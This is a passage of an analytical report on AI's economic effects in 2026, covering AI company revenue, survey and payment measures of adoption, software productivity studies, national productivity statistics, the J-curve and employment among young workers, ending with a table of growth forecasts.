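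AI companies also sell to each other. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that trained their own models on Claude's answers. That is about $1.7–2.3 billion, based on nine months' revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic is trying to limit such training, so this revenue may not last.

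Adding up the revenue of different AI companies can count the same money twice. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool and the tool's maker pays $80 of that to a model developer, the two companies together report $180 of revenue from $100 of spending. Revenue can also be misleading when a few large buyers provide much of it. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers provided about a quarter.

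Low prices may attract customers who would leave if they had to pay the full cost. OpenAI's losses are consistent with such pricing, but they don't prove that it loses money on each sale, because its costs include research and the training of future models. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter, although its ordinary accounts showed an operating loss of $567 million.

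### Investment as a sign of expectations

Spending on data centres reflects what companies expect AI to earn. By November, Anthropic had signed contracts that run as far as 2045, despite Amodei's fear of buying computing capacity too early. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Its managers evidently expect demand to grow a great deal and are risking the company on it, but their confidence is weak evidence of how much customers benefit from AI now.

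Investors' expectations can change within days. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some financial details. Claude's usefulness had not fallen by a similar proportion in that time. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, above its planned range, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

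The sale raised about $79 billion for Anthropic, less than a tenth of its commitments. Some of Anthropic's computing suppliers are also its investors, so part of the money they invest comes back to them as sales. The prospectus warns that some suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres. If lenders lost confidence, developers could run short of computing capacity and AI progress could slow, even while customers were buying more AI.

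## Surveys and usage records of AI adoption

Revenue shows what customers pay for AI, but not how many people use it or how much of their work it does. Surveys and usage records are better measures of both, but their figures for American adoption range from about a fifth to almost nine tenths, mainly because they measure different things. Some count firms in which anybody has used AI, and others count workers, hours, payments, or tasks that people have handed over to AI completely.

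### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in a survey sent to around 200,000 businesses every two weeks. About 20,000 reply, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a factory that used AI only in its accounts department could reasonably have said no. The share that said yes grew from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% two years later.

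In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. Reported use was 159% higher than under the old question in manufacturing and 47% higher in professional services. Most of this increase came from the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series overstates the growth in adoption.

The share of firms reporting AI use has risen more slowly under the new question. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By July it was 21.7%, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The AI Divide In Businesses* (2026). Firms had predicted their use quite well. A government working paper described by TechInformed (2026) found that just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and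 just over 21% did.

We can project this trend using the odds of adoption, the number of users divided by the number of non-users. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain, and steady growth in the odds produces this pattern. Adoption rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026, which raised the odds by 28%, from 0.22 to 0.28. If the odds keep growing at that pace, half of American firms will use AI around the end of 2029, and 90% will in 2035.

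The projection is sensitive to small errors. If the true shares were 19% and 21%, AI use would not reach half of firms until 2033. An error of one percentage point is quite possible in a survey with a low response rate, so the Census figures are compatible with both fairly fast and fairly slow adoption.

### Why other sources find more users

Surveys of workers find much higher adoption than surveys of firms. Every quarter, about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer questions about their work in the Real-Time Population Survey. The share of employed people who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in August 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). If the odds that a worker uses it keep growing at the same pace, half of workers will use it by early 2027, almost three years before half of firms do.

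AI adoption can be higher among workers than among firms because most firms are small, but most workers are employed by large ones. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ 27% of workers. Fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees, and these employ 56%. In an economy with 99 firms of five employees each and one firm of 1,000, if the large firm and ten of the small ones use AI, 11% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 70% of the workers.

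Allen thinks such differences in who is counted are probably the main reason for the gap between the Census figure of 18% and the 78% found by the Survey of Business Uncertainty. The 78% is the share of the labour force working at firms that used AI in November 2025, based on answers from senior executives. But Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment and got only 32%. Firm size therefore explains about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys.

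Wording and the choice of respondent probably account for much of the rest. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census may think only of substantial uses. About a tenth of these firms say they don't know whether they use AI. Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to say that their company is keeping up. Many use little AI themselves. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that executives surveyed at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that 28% did not use it at all.

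The highest adoption figures tend to come from groups that are unlikely to be typical. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 88% for the organisations surveyed. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses used AI, but it surveyed only graduates of its own training programme for entrepreneurs (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports a more demanding measure from an August survey, in which 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

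Payment records measure adoption without relying on anyone's memory. Ramp (2026), which provides company credit cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 American businesses, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. By this measure, adoption reached 55.9% in September 2026, 12.1 percentage points higher than a year earlier. The latest figure from Ramp Economics Lab (2026), the company's research group, is 56.8% for October.

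Ramp says its index probably understates adoption, because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. But the index could overstate national adoption, because firms that choose a young financial technology company may also be more willing to buy AI. Firm size does not explain why Ramp's figure differs from the Census Bureau's, since even among small businesses on Ramp, half pay for AI.

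| Source | What it counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 21.7% | July 2026 |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm used AI | 32% | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | May 2026 |
| Ramp | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | 56.8% | October 2026 |
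| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| Goldman Sachs | Small businesses from its programme that use AI | 86% | August 2026 |

AI developers also have records of what people do with their products. OpenAI counts hundreds of millions of weekly ChatGPT users, but someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who uses it all day at work. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the work task they resemble. The index can show what Claude's users ask for, but not how many people do the same tasks without AI.

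Sorting conversations by task is also difficult. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared its own worker survey with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The four sources matched poorly, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that officially includes this task. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a contract is doing legal work, but a program that classifies the conversation from its text alone may label it as editing.

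### How much of the work AI does

Counting the firms that use AI is a poor way to measure how much they use it. A company with 10,000 employees counts as one adopter whether a single team uses a chatbot or every employee relies on AI agents. The Census figure would therefore stay the same if all current users doubled their use.

Even within one survey, the measured adoption rate depends heavily on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 16% used it every day. Allen cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey in which 8% used AI daily, so the share of daily users doubled in about a year.

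The share of working hours that involve AI is a more direct measure of how heavily people use it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) reports that AI assisted with 4.1% of all working hours in 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of employees who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If users work about as many hours as other people, the share of a user's hours that involved AI rose only from roughly 15% to 16%, so most of the growth came from new users. These figures are workers' own estimates, and they may miss work that an agent does while its user is busy with something else.

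Firms also tend to use AI in only a few business functions, such as sales. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopting firms used it in three or fewer. Bick and colleagues found a similar pattern among workers and call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%.

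Payments are even more unequal. In September 2026, the median firm that paid for AI on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee, less than many personal subscriptions cost. In the top 1% of paying firms, the median was $9,567.53 per employee, about 600 times as much. Some of those firms probably sell software that runs on Claude or GPT, in which case part of their spending pays for AI that their customers use.

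Recent spending figures can also change after publication. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported that spending per employee in the top 1% had fallen from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. He warned that the numbers might be revised, and Ramp's later figure for August is $8,568, higher than the July figure he gave. The apparent fall may have been due mainly to late data.

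Very few users hand work over to AI completely. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that in a survey of small-business workers by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos, only 6% of AI users said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. Among Goldman Sachs's graduates who use AI, 63% use it daily, but The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% had AI agents. On 30 November 2026, Ramp Economics Lab reported that people still direct and supervise most of the AI that businesses pay for.

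### Comparison with computers and the internet

Claims that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies often compare different things, such as accounts worldwide for one technology and American households for another. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) measure the share of Americans who use each technology, counting time from its first mass-market product. By that measure, generative AI has spread faster overall than the personal computer (PC) or the internet. At work, it has spread about as fast as the PC.

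The newsletter Analytics Drift makes a less careful version of the comparison, attributing to Stanford the claim that 53% of the global population adopted generative AI within three years. That would be more than four billion people, which is hard to believe because Allen's figures show that only about half of working-age Americans used generative AI outside work in November 2025.

Even a fair comparison of AI and PC adoption favours AI in one respect, because AI is easier to try. In the early 1980s, a PC was expensive and its buyer had to learn to operate it, whereas anyone with a phone can now try a chatbot in a minute for free. This is an advantage for AI, but it also means that having used AI indicates less commitment than having used a PC did. A firm that bought computers for its typists in 1985 had probably changed more of its work than one where a few people ask ChatGPT to improve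 their emails.

The comparison of adoption at work is therefore more informative about the economy, and it partly supports both sides. Accelerationists can point out that AI has spread among workers as quickly as the PC, one of the most important technologies of the 20th century. Skeptics can reply that AI needed no new equipment on workers' desks, so we would expect it to be well ahead of the PC if it were as easy to put to work as it is to try.

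### Slow organisations or missing capabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute shallow use to the time people and institutions need to adapt. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls this explanation "cope", a comforting excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs require. Patel borrows an argument from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once, so an AI with the same abilities should too.

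Patel thinks the ability AI lacks is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that depend on local knowledge. Nobody would build a separate training programme for each. An employer can correct a new human assistant a few times and expect her to remember.

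Patel sees support for this view in AI companies' paying experts to create practice material for particular skills, such as building financial models in Excel. He argues that much of this effort would be pointless if their models could soon learn such skills on the job. He concludes that models are becoming impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only at the slower rate pessimists predict. He expected AI developers to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. OpenAI and Anthropic already have a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion, so revenue may reach that level before 2030.

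Byrnes's comparison assumes that equal ability would bring equally fast adoption. Employers already have contracts, insurance and long experience in dealing with human staff. If an employee sends a client's file to the wrong person, the firm knows who is responsible and what to do. With an AI system, the firm may have to work this out before adopting it, however capable the system is.

#### Firms and countries with the same tools

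If organisations are the obstacle, use should vary widely among people who have access to the same models and do similar work, and it does. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large differences in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the workforce and in the types of firm explained an important part of this variation. Adoption was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. European firms can buy most of the same models as American firms, so the models' limitations cannot be the main reason for the gap between them.

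In many tasks, a sizeable minority of workers use AI and the rest do not. If AI were useless for these tasks, hardly anyone would use it, and if it were plainly useful and easy to adopt, nearly everyone would. Clerical workers use AI less than predicted from their tasks, and Bick and colleagues think privacy rules and modest technical skills may hold them back. People with more freedom in how they work use it more than predicted.

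Few people used ChatGPT's reasoning models before OpenAI made model selection automatic. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that even among paying users, fewer than 7% used these models on a given day, although they had already paid for them.

Comparisons between firms are harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), firms in the top tenth by usage produce 8.3 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms, and the gap is widening. But OpenAI picks the top tenth by how much they use AI, so some gap is inevitable. A software company also has more work that suits current models than a hotel does. A better study would compare firms in the same industry, with the same product and similar tasks, after giving only some of them training and permission to connect AI to their internal systems.

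#### What happens when models improve

If missing capabilities are the obstacle, adoption should rise soon after a much better model appears. Ramp's data for 2025 fit this. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* links that year's rapid rise to a large improvement in models, and links November's flat reading of 45% to that effect wearing off. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* describes several other surveys that seemed to show a plateau at about the same time. The plateau was short. Ramp's figure passed 50% in March 2026, and the worker survey recorded its largest quarterly increase while people were discussing the slowdown.

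The next big improvement had a weaker effect. Kharazian describes business adoption of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models on sale in summer 2026, as "mediocre". Some companies made cheaper models the default because these did the job well enough. Fable 5 may still have been unable to take over the work that would have justified its price, or firms may not yet have reorganised enough to give it such work. Prices were also falling, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of capability.

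A cleaner test would follow the same firms before and after a model release, with the price unchanged, and measure how many tasks the AI finishes without help. If capability was the limit, that number should rise within weeks at most firms, especially for tasks the old model failed. If organisation was the limit, the rise should occur mainly at firms that had already changed their procedures. The number of adopters is a poor measure for this test because a firm that already uses AI cannot adopt it again.

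AI companies offer a partial test because they face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than almost anyone. Yet Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people, and OpenAI's staff had to step in on more than half of the successful longer research tasks there. Slow procurement and nervous managers cannot explain much of this, so it supports Patel's view on whole jobs. For simpler assistance, which existing models can already give, the differences in adoption between countries and between workers in the same occupation support Narayanan and Kapoor.

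Both explanations apply to a firm's unwritten knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an organisational obstacle, because the firm has to work out how to use AI in its own setting. Patel treats it as a missing capability in the model, because a new employee would pick up the same knowledge on the job. Unlike them, he thinks that if a model could learn this way, firms would take on AI workers more easily than they hire people. He also expects it to take another five to ten years for models to learn on the job as well as people do, so his near-term adoption forecast is closer to the skeptics' than his criticism of them suggests.

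## Productivity and employment data

A company can use AI every day without producing more. To find out whether AI raises output, economists look at finished work, profits, national statistics and jobs. The gains are largest when economists count what one worker does, and shrink as the measure gets closer to what customers receive.

### From code to finished software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and gave researchers access to its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, the unit the company had used for its target. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for review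 before it becomes part of the program.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. These averages cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. The increase reflects everything that changed at the company, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more.

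The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Developers who do more work will also use more AI, even if AI isn't the reason they do more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods count part of AI's effect as a general change over time, because most of the company sped up at the same time in early 2026.

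The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, each additional pull request cost about $60 in AI use, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time.

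That price does not include the time people spent reviewing the code. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but only weak evidence about whether the code will be harder to maintain in two years.

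He and his colleagues consider their results an upper bound rather than an industry average, since few companies are as keen on AI or have as much new code as this one. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers on mature projects. Pull requests measure activity, and outsiders can't tell from them whether the company's customers got a better product.

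*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up an AI tool with similar developers who had not. According to Quartz (2026), the study combined public GitHub data with internal records from Microsoft, which owns the site. Developers saved 40% more changes to their code with tools that complete a line as they type, 140% more once they also had interactive agents, and 180% more once they had agents that work alone.

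The gains were much smaller in finished software. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the versions that developers make available to users. For interactive agents, IT Brew reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. The rise in pull requests is not far from He and colleagues' 46%, so the gain at their company might also look small if measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues then checked four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

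### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI and human effort. To see what that implies, suppose that AI multiplies coding by A, that coding makes up a share s of the cost of software, and that all other work stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, total output is multiplied by

(s/A³ + 1 − s)^(−1/3)

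If coding is half the cost, 2.8 times as much coding raises output by 24%, which is close to the 30% rise in releases. On the same assumptions, infinitely fast coding would raise output by 26%, so even a perfect coding agent would add almost nothing more until something else speeds up.

Review is one possible bottleneck, as He and colleagues' company discovered, and testing is another. A bank that changes its payment software has to run it alongside the old version, try it with other banks' systems and show auditors the results. Much of this takes just as long even if the code was written faster. Coordination can also get harder as code gets faster to write. Two teams that each rewrite their half of a program in an afternoon may spend the next week finding out why the halves no longer work together.

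AI could eventually help with all three. Demand, however, depends on people who have no part in making the software. Someone who spends two hours a day on her phone will not spend four just because the app store has twice as many apps. She may benefit from switching to a better app, but total use would not change.

Some of the apparent loss may come from how output is measured. A team that releases monthly will still make twelve releases a year if it doubles its work, but each release will contain more. App marketplaces also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. But if AI had nearly tripled the amount of software in any sense that mattered to the public, some increase in use would probably be visible by now.

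### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, describes a survey of executives at almost 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is much closer to Anthropic's modest scenario than to its extreme one.

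In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, about 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as a year earlier, although many more large firms were scaling up agents. This supports the skeptics, but the share doesn't measure the size of the effect. A firm that gained 0.1% last year and 5% this year counts the same in both surveys, so the share could stay flat while the total effect grew many times over. Executives also have to guess what their profit would have been without AI, and firms may have spent money on several other changes at the same time.

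Profits can understate the benefit of AI even when firms measure them perfectly. Suppose every accountancy firm in a city uses AI to cut the cost of a tax return from $200 to $150. If strong competition lowers the price by $50 too, the firms' profits don't change, and their customers get the whole benefit. A firm's sales can overstate the benefit. If one firm adopts AI first and takes a hundred clients from its rivals, its sales rise, but the city still needs the same number of tax returns.

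A better study would compare output and prices across a whole industry. National statistics cover both for every industry, though many things besides AI affect the figures.

### National productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour productivity by dividing the output of nonfarm businesses by the hours worked in them. Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% between July and September 2026. This means it rose by about 0.9% in the quarter, which would amount to 3.6% if that growth continued for a year. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to September.

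Labor productivity growth of 2.1% is ordinary and equals the average since 1947, according to the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has improved since the period between 2007 and 2019, when it averaged 1.5%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% since the end of 2019, but that period includes the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT came out. Annual growth rose from −1.5% in 2022 to 3.0% in 2024, according to the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and some of the later growth may be recovery from 2022.

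Quarterly figures vary far more, and the Bureau often changes them months later:

| Quarter | Earlier estimate of annualised growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| January–March 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.6% | |

One strong quarter is therefore weak evidence of an AI boom. The first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 was 4.9%, but The Productivity Institute put growth over the whole year at only 1.9%. Revisions can also change the longer trend. In March 2026, the Bureau lowered its estimate of the hours Americans worked in 2024 and 2025. Its estimate of output stayed the same, so average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. Until they are corrected, errors in payroll data can look like the effect of AI on productivity.

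#### AI's share of the growth

Building AI raises GDP before anyone uses it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment grew at an annualised rate of 37.4% in information-processing equipment and 9.6% in software. When a construction firm builds a data centre, its work counts towards GDP even if the building stands empty. Imported equipment adds much less because statisticians subtract imports from GDP. If a company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, so GDP does not change.

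Total factor productivity growth excludes the contribution of extra equipment, but it still combines the effect of AI with the effects of better management, a shift towards more productive industries and changes in how fully firms use their factories. A direct estimate of AI's effect has to start from how much people use AI.

Workers' estimates of the share of their hours assisted by AI rose by a little over one percentage point a year between 2024 and mid-2026. If AI makes an assisted hour 30% more productive, the extra use adds about 0.4% to effective labour each year. Labour earns just over half of business income, so this would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. If AI doubled the value of every assisted hour, it would add about 0.6 points. This calculation leaves out agents working unattended and assumes that AI has not become more useful per assisted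 hour since 2024.

A contribution of 0.2 points would be impossible to see in the national data, because the revision to the last quarter of 2025 alone removed about 0.3 points from that year's growth. If yearly growth normally varied by 1.2 points around its average, economists would need about six years of data to distinguish a lasting increase of one point from chance, though they would notice a jump of ten points in the first year.

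The national figures are therefore useful mainly for ruling out extremes. Growth like that in Anthropic's extreme scenario had clearly not begun by autumn 2026, and hardly anyone claims that it had. But the figures are compatible with both Acemoglu's forecast of 0.7% over a decade and a contribution several times as large.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for why a powerful technology might have little effect on measured productivity at first. Firms have to redesign their work, retrain people and develop new products before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. Statisticians count the computers a firm buys as investment, but mostly not the months its staff spend working out how to use them.

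A hypothetical company with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to rebuild its procedures around AI, and sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new procedures are worth $1 million, the company produced as much as before, but the statistics left out the procedures. Two years later, all 100 employees are back at their usual work and the company sells $12 million of goods. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although the true increase is at most 20%. Part of that 20% is a return on the earlier investment, which the statistics never counted as an input. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

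Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the idea to computers. After allowing for the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, they found that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. They inferred the hidden investment partly from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm that has reorganised well. This method will give too high an estimate if investors are too optimistic, which is a serious worry with AI.

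The results from He and colleagues fit half of the theory. The gain grew over many months of use, and the company had to rebuild its review process to achieve it. But pull requests rose as soon as developers adopted AI, so there was no initial dip.

#### What would count against it

Supporters of the J-curve can excuse any disappointing figure by saying that the gains are still coming. The idea is more useful if they set limits on how large the hidden gains can be and how long they can stay hidden.

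Official statistics understate growth only while unmeasured investment is rising. To lower measured growth by one percentage point every year, firms would have to increase that investment by about 1% of national output every year, or roughly $300 billion in the United States. After five years, they would be spending 5% of output on unmeasured reorganisation. If ordinary staff did the work, it would take about one working hour in 20, which time-use surveys of employees could detect. If employees spend only a few hours a year on AI training, the J-curve cannot be lowering measured growth by much.

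Another test compares firms that began reorganising around AI in 2023 and 2024 with similar firms that bought the same tools but reorganised later or not at all. If the theory is right, measured output per hour should become higher at the early firms. If they show no advantage by 2029, after five years of heavy spending on new procedures, their investment would look wasted rather than hidden. Factories near hydroelectric plants reorganised and gained within about ten years, so a supporter of the theory who asks for 30 years needs to explain why AI is slower.

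In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the upturn had become visible, citing an estimate of about 2.7% productivity growth for 2025. The Bureau's first annual figure, published in March, was 2.2%, and by August it had been revised to 2.1%. The lower figures count against his reading of that year, but a half-point error in one year hardly refutes the theory. There would be much stronger evidence against it if growth stayed near 2% through the end of the decade while businesses stopped increasing their spending on reorganisation.

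### Why employment can rise or fall

The number of people an industry needs is its output divided by output per worker. If AI makes translators 25% more productive and competition passes the saving on to customers, the price of a translation falls by 20%. If customers then order 10% more, employment falls by 12%. If they order 40% more, because translating manuals and menus has become worthwhile, employment rises by 12%. The result depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price, which nobody can work out from the technology alone.

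The rest of the economy also adjusts. Customers who spend less on translation can spend more on other things, and the businesses that provide them may hire. This can take years, and the new jobs may suit different people. Within one firm, AI can raise demand for experienced staff who check its work and lower demand for the beginners who used to do that work. People disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower national employment. In *Firm Data on AI*, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected an increase of 0.5%.

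The Tribune reports that business output grew at an annualised rate of 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked grew by 0.1%. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since 1947. American employers had already slowed their hiring in 2025, when they added 584,000 jobs by the first count, compared with 2.0 million in 2024. Economists quoted in ColoradoBiz cited trade and immigration policy as causes, as well as AI. If sales hold up, output per hour rises whether firms can't find workers or don't need them, so it is hard to tell which is happening from productivity figures alone.

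There is no sign of mass dismissals. Layoffs in September 2026 were little changed at 1.6 million, while 3.4 million people quit, which workers seldom do when they expect trouble finding another job. But firms can also cut staff by not replacing those who leave. This would mainly hurt people looking for their first job.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for such an effect in payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. Their first study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of young workers in the most exposed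 jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

The 19% is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment in the exposed group fell by 9% while employment in the comparison group rose by 12%, the gap would be about 19%. Some of the missing workers may never have entered the occupation and may work elsewhere.

The age pattern fits well with AI as a cause, because beginners do more of the well-defined work that a model can take over, while experienced staff have more knowledge that isn't written down. The 2025 study also compared occupations within the same firms, so a bad year for one company cannot explain the result. It found that employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate work, and much less where they use it for assistance.

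However, other changes affected the same occupations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose in 2022. Remote work is another possible explanation, because most jobs that AI can do on a screen are also jobs that people can do from home. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues who sit near them. When those colleagues work from home, training a beginner costs more, and employers may prefer experienced workers. Jobs that people can do from home are also easier to move to cheaper countries.

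If remote work caused the gap, young workers should also have lost ground in jobs that people can do at home but AI does badly, and the losses should have begun before AI was very useful. If AI caused it, the gap should appear in AI-exposed jobs that people must do on site, and should widen when models improve. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that their results largely held when they left out technology firms and jobs suited to remote work. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain part of it.

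*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. The Yale Budget Lab studied the whole American workforce in 2025 and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

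Both studies cover the years before capable agents, so they are stronger evidence about chatbots than about the AI of late 2026. Denmark also did not have the American hiring boom or the same rush to cut technology jobs. The findings are compatible with a loss of employment among American beginners, which an average over all workers can hide. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 1% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would be a large change for new computer science graduates but would lower the national total by only about 0.2%, which is too small to notice in national figures.

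## Expert forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

The economic data for 2026 are consistent with very different futures, so both sides rely heavily on forecasts. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he sorts the forecasters into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". Almost all the economists expect AI to add less than three points a year, while the insiders expect far more. The table shows some of the estimates.

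| Forecast | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | Adoption follows historical patterns |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Applies to the ten years after widespread adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | AI also speeds up innovation |
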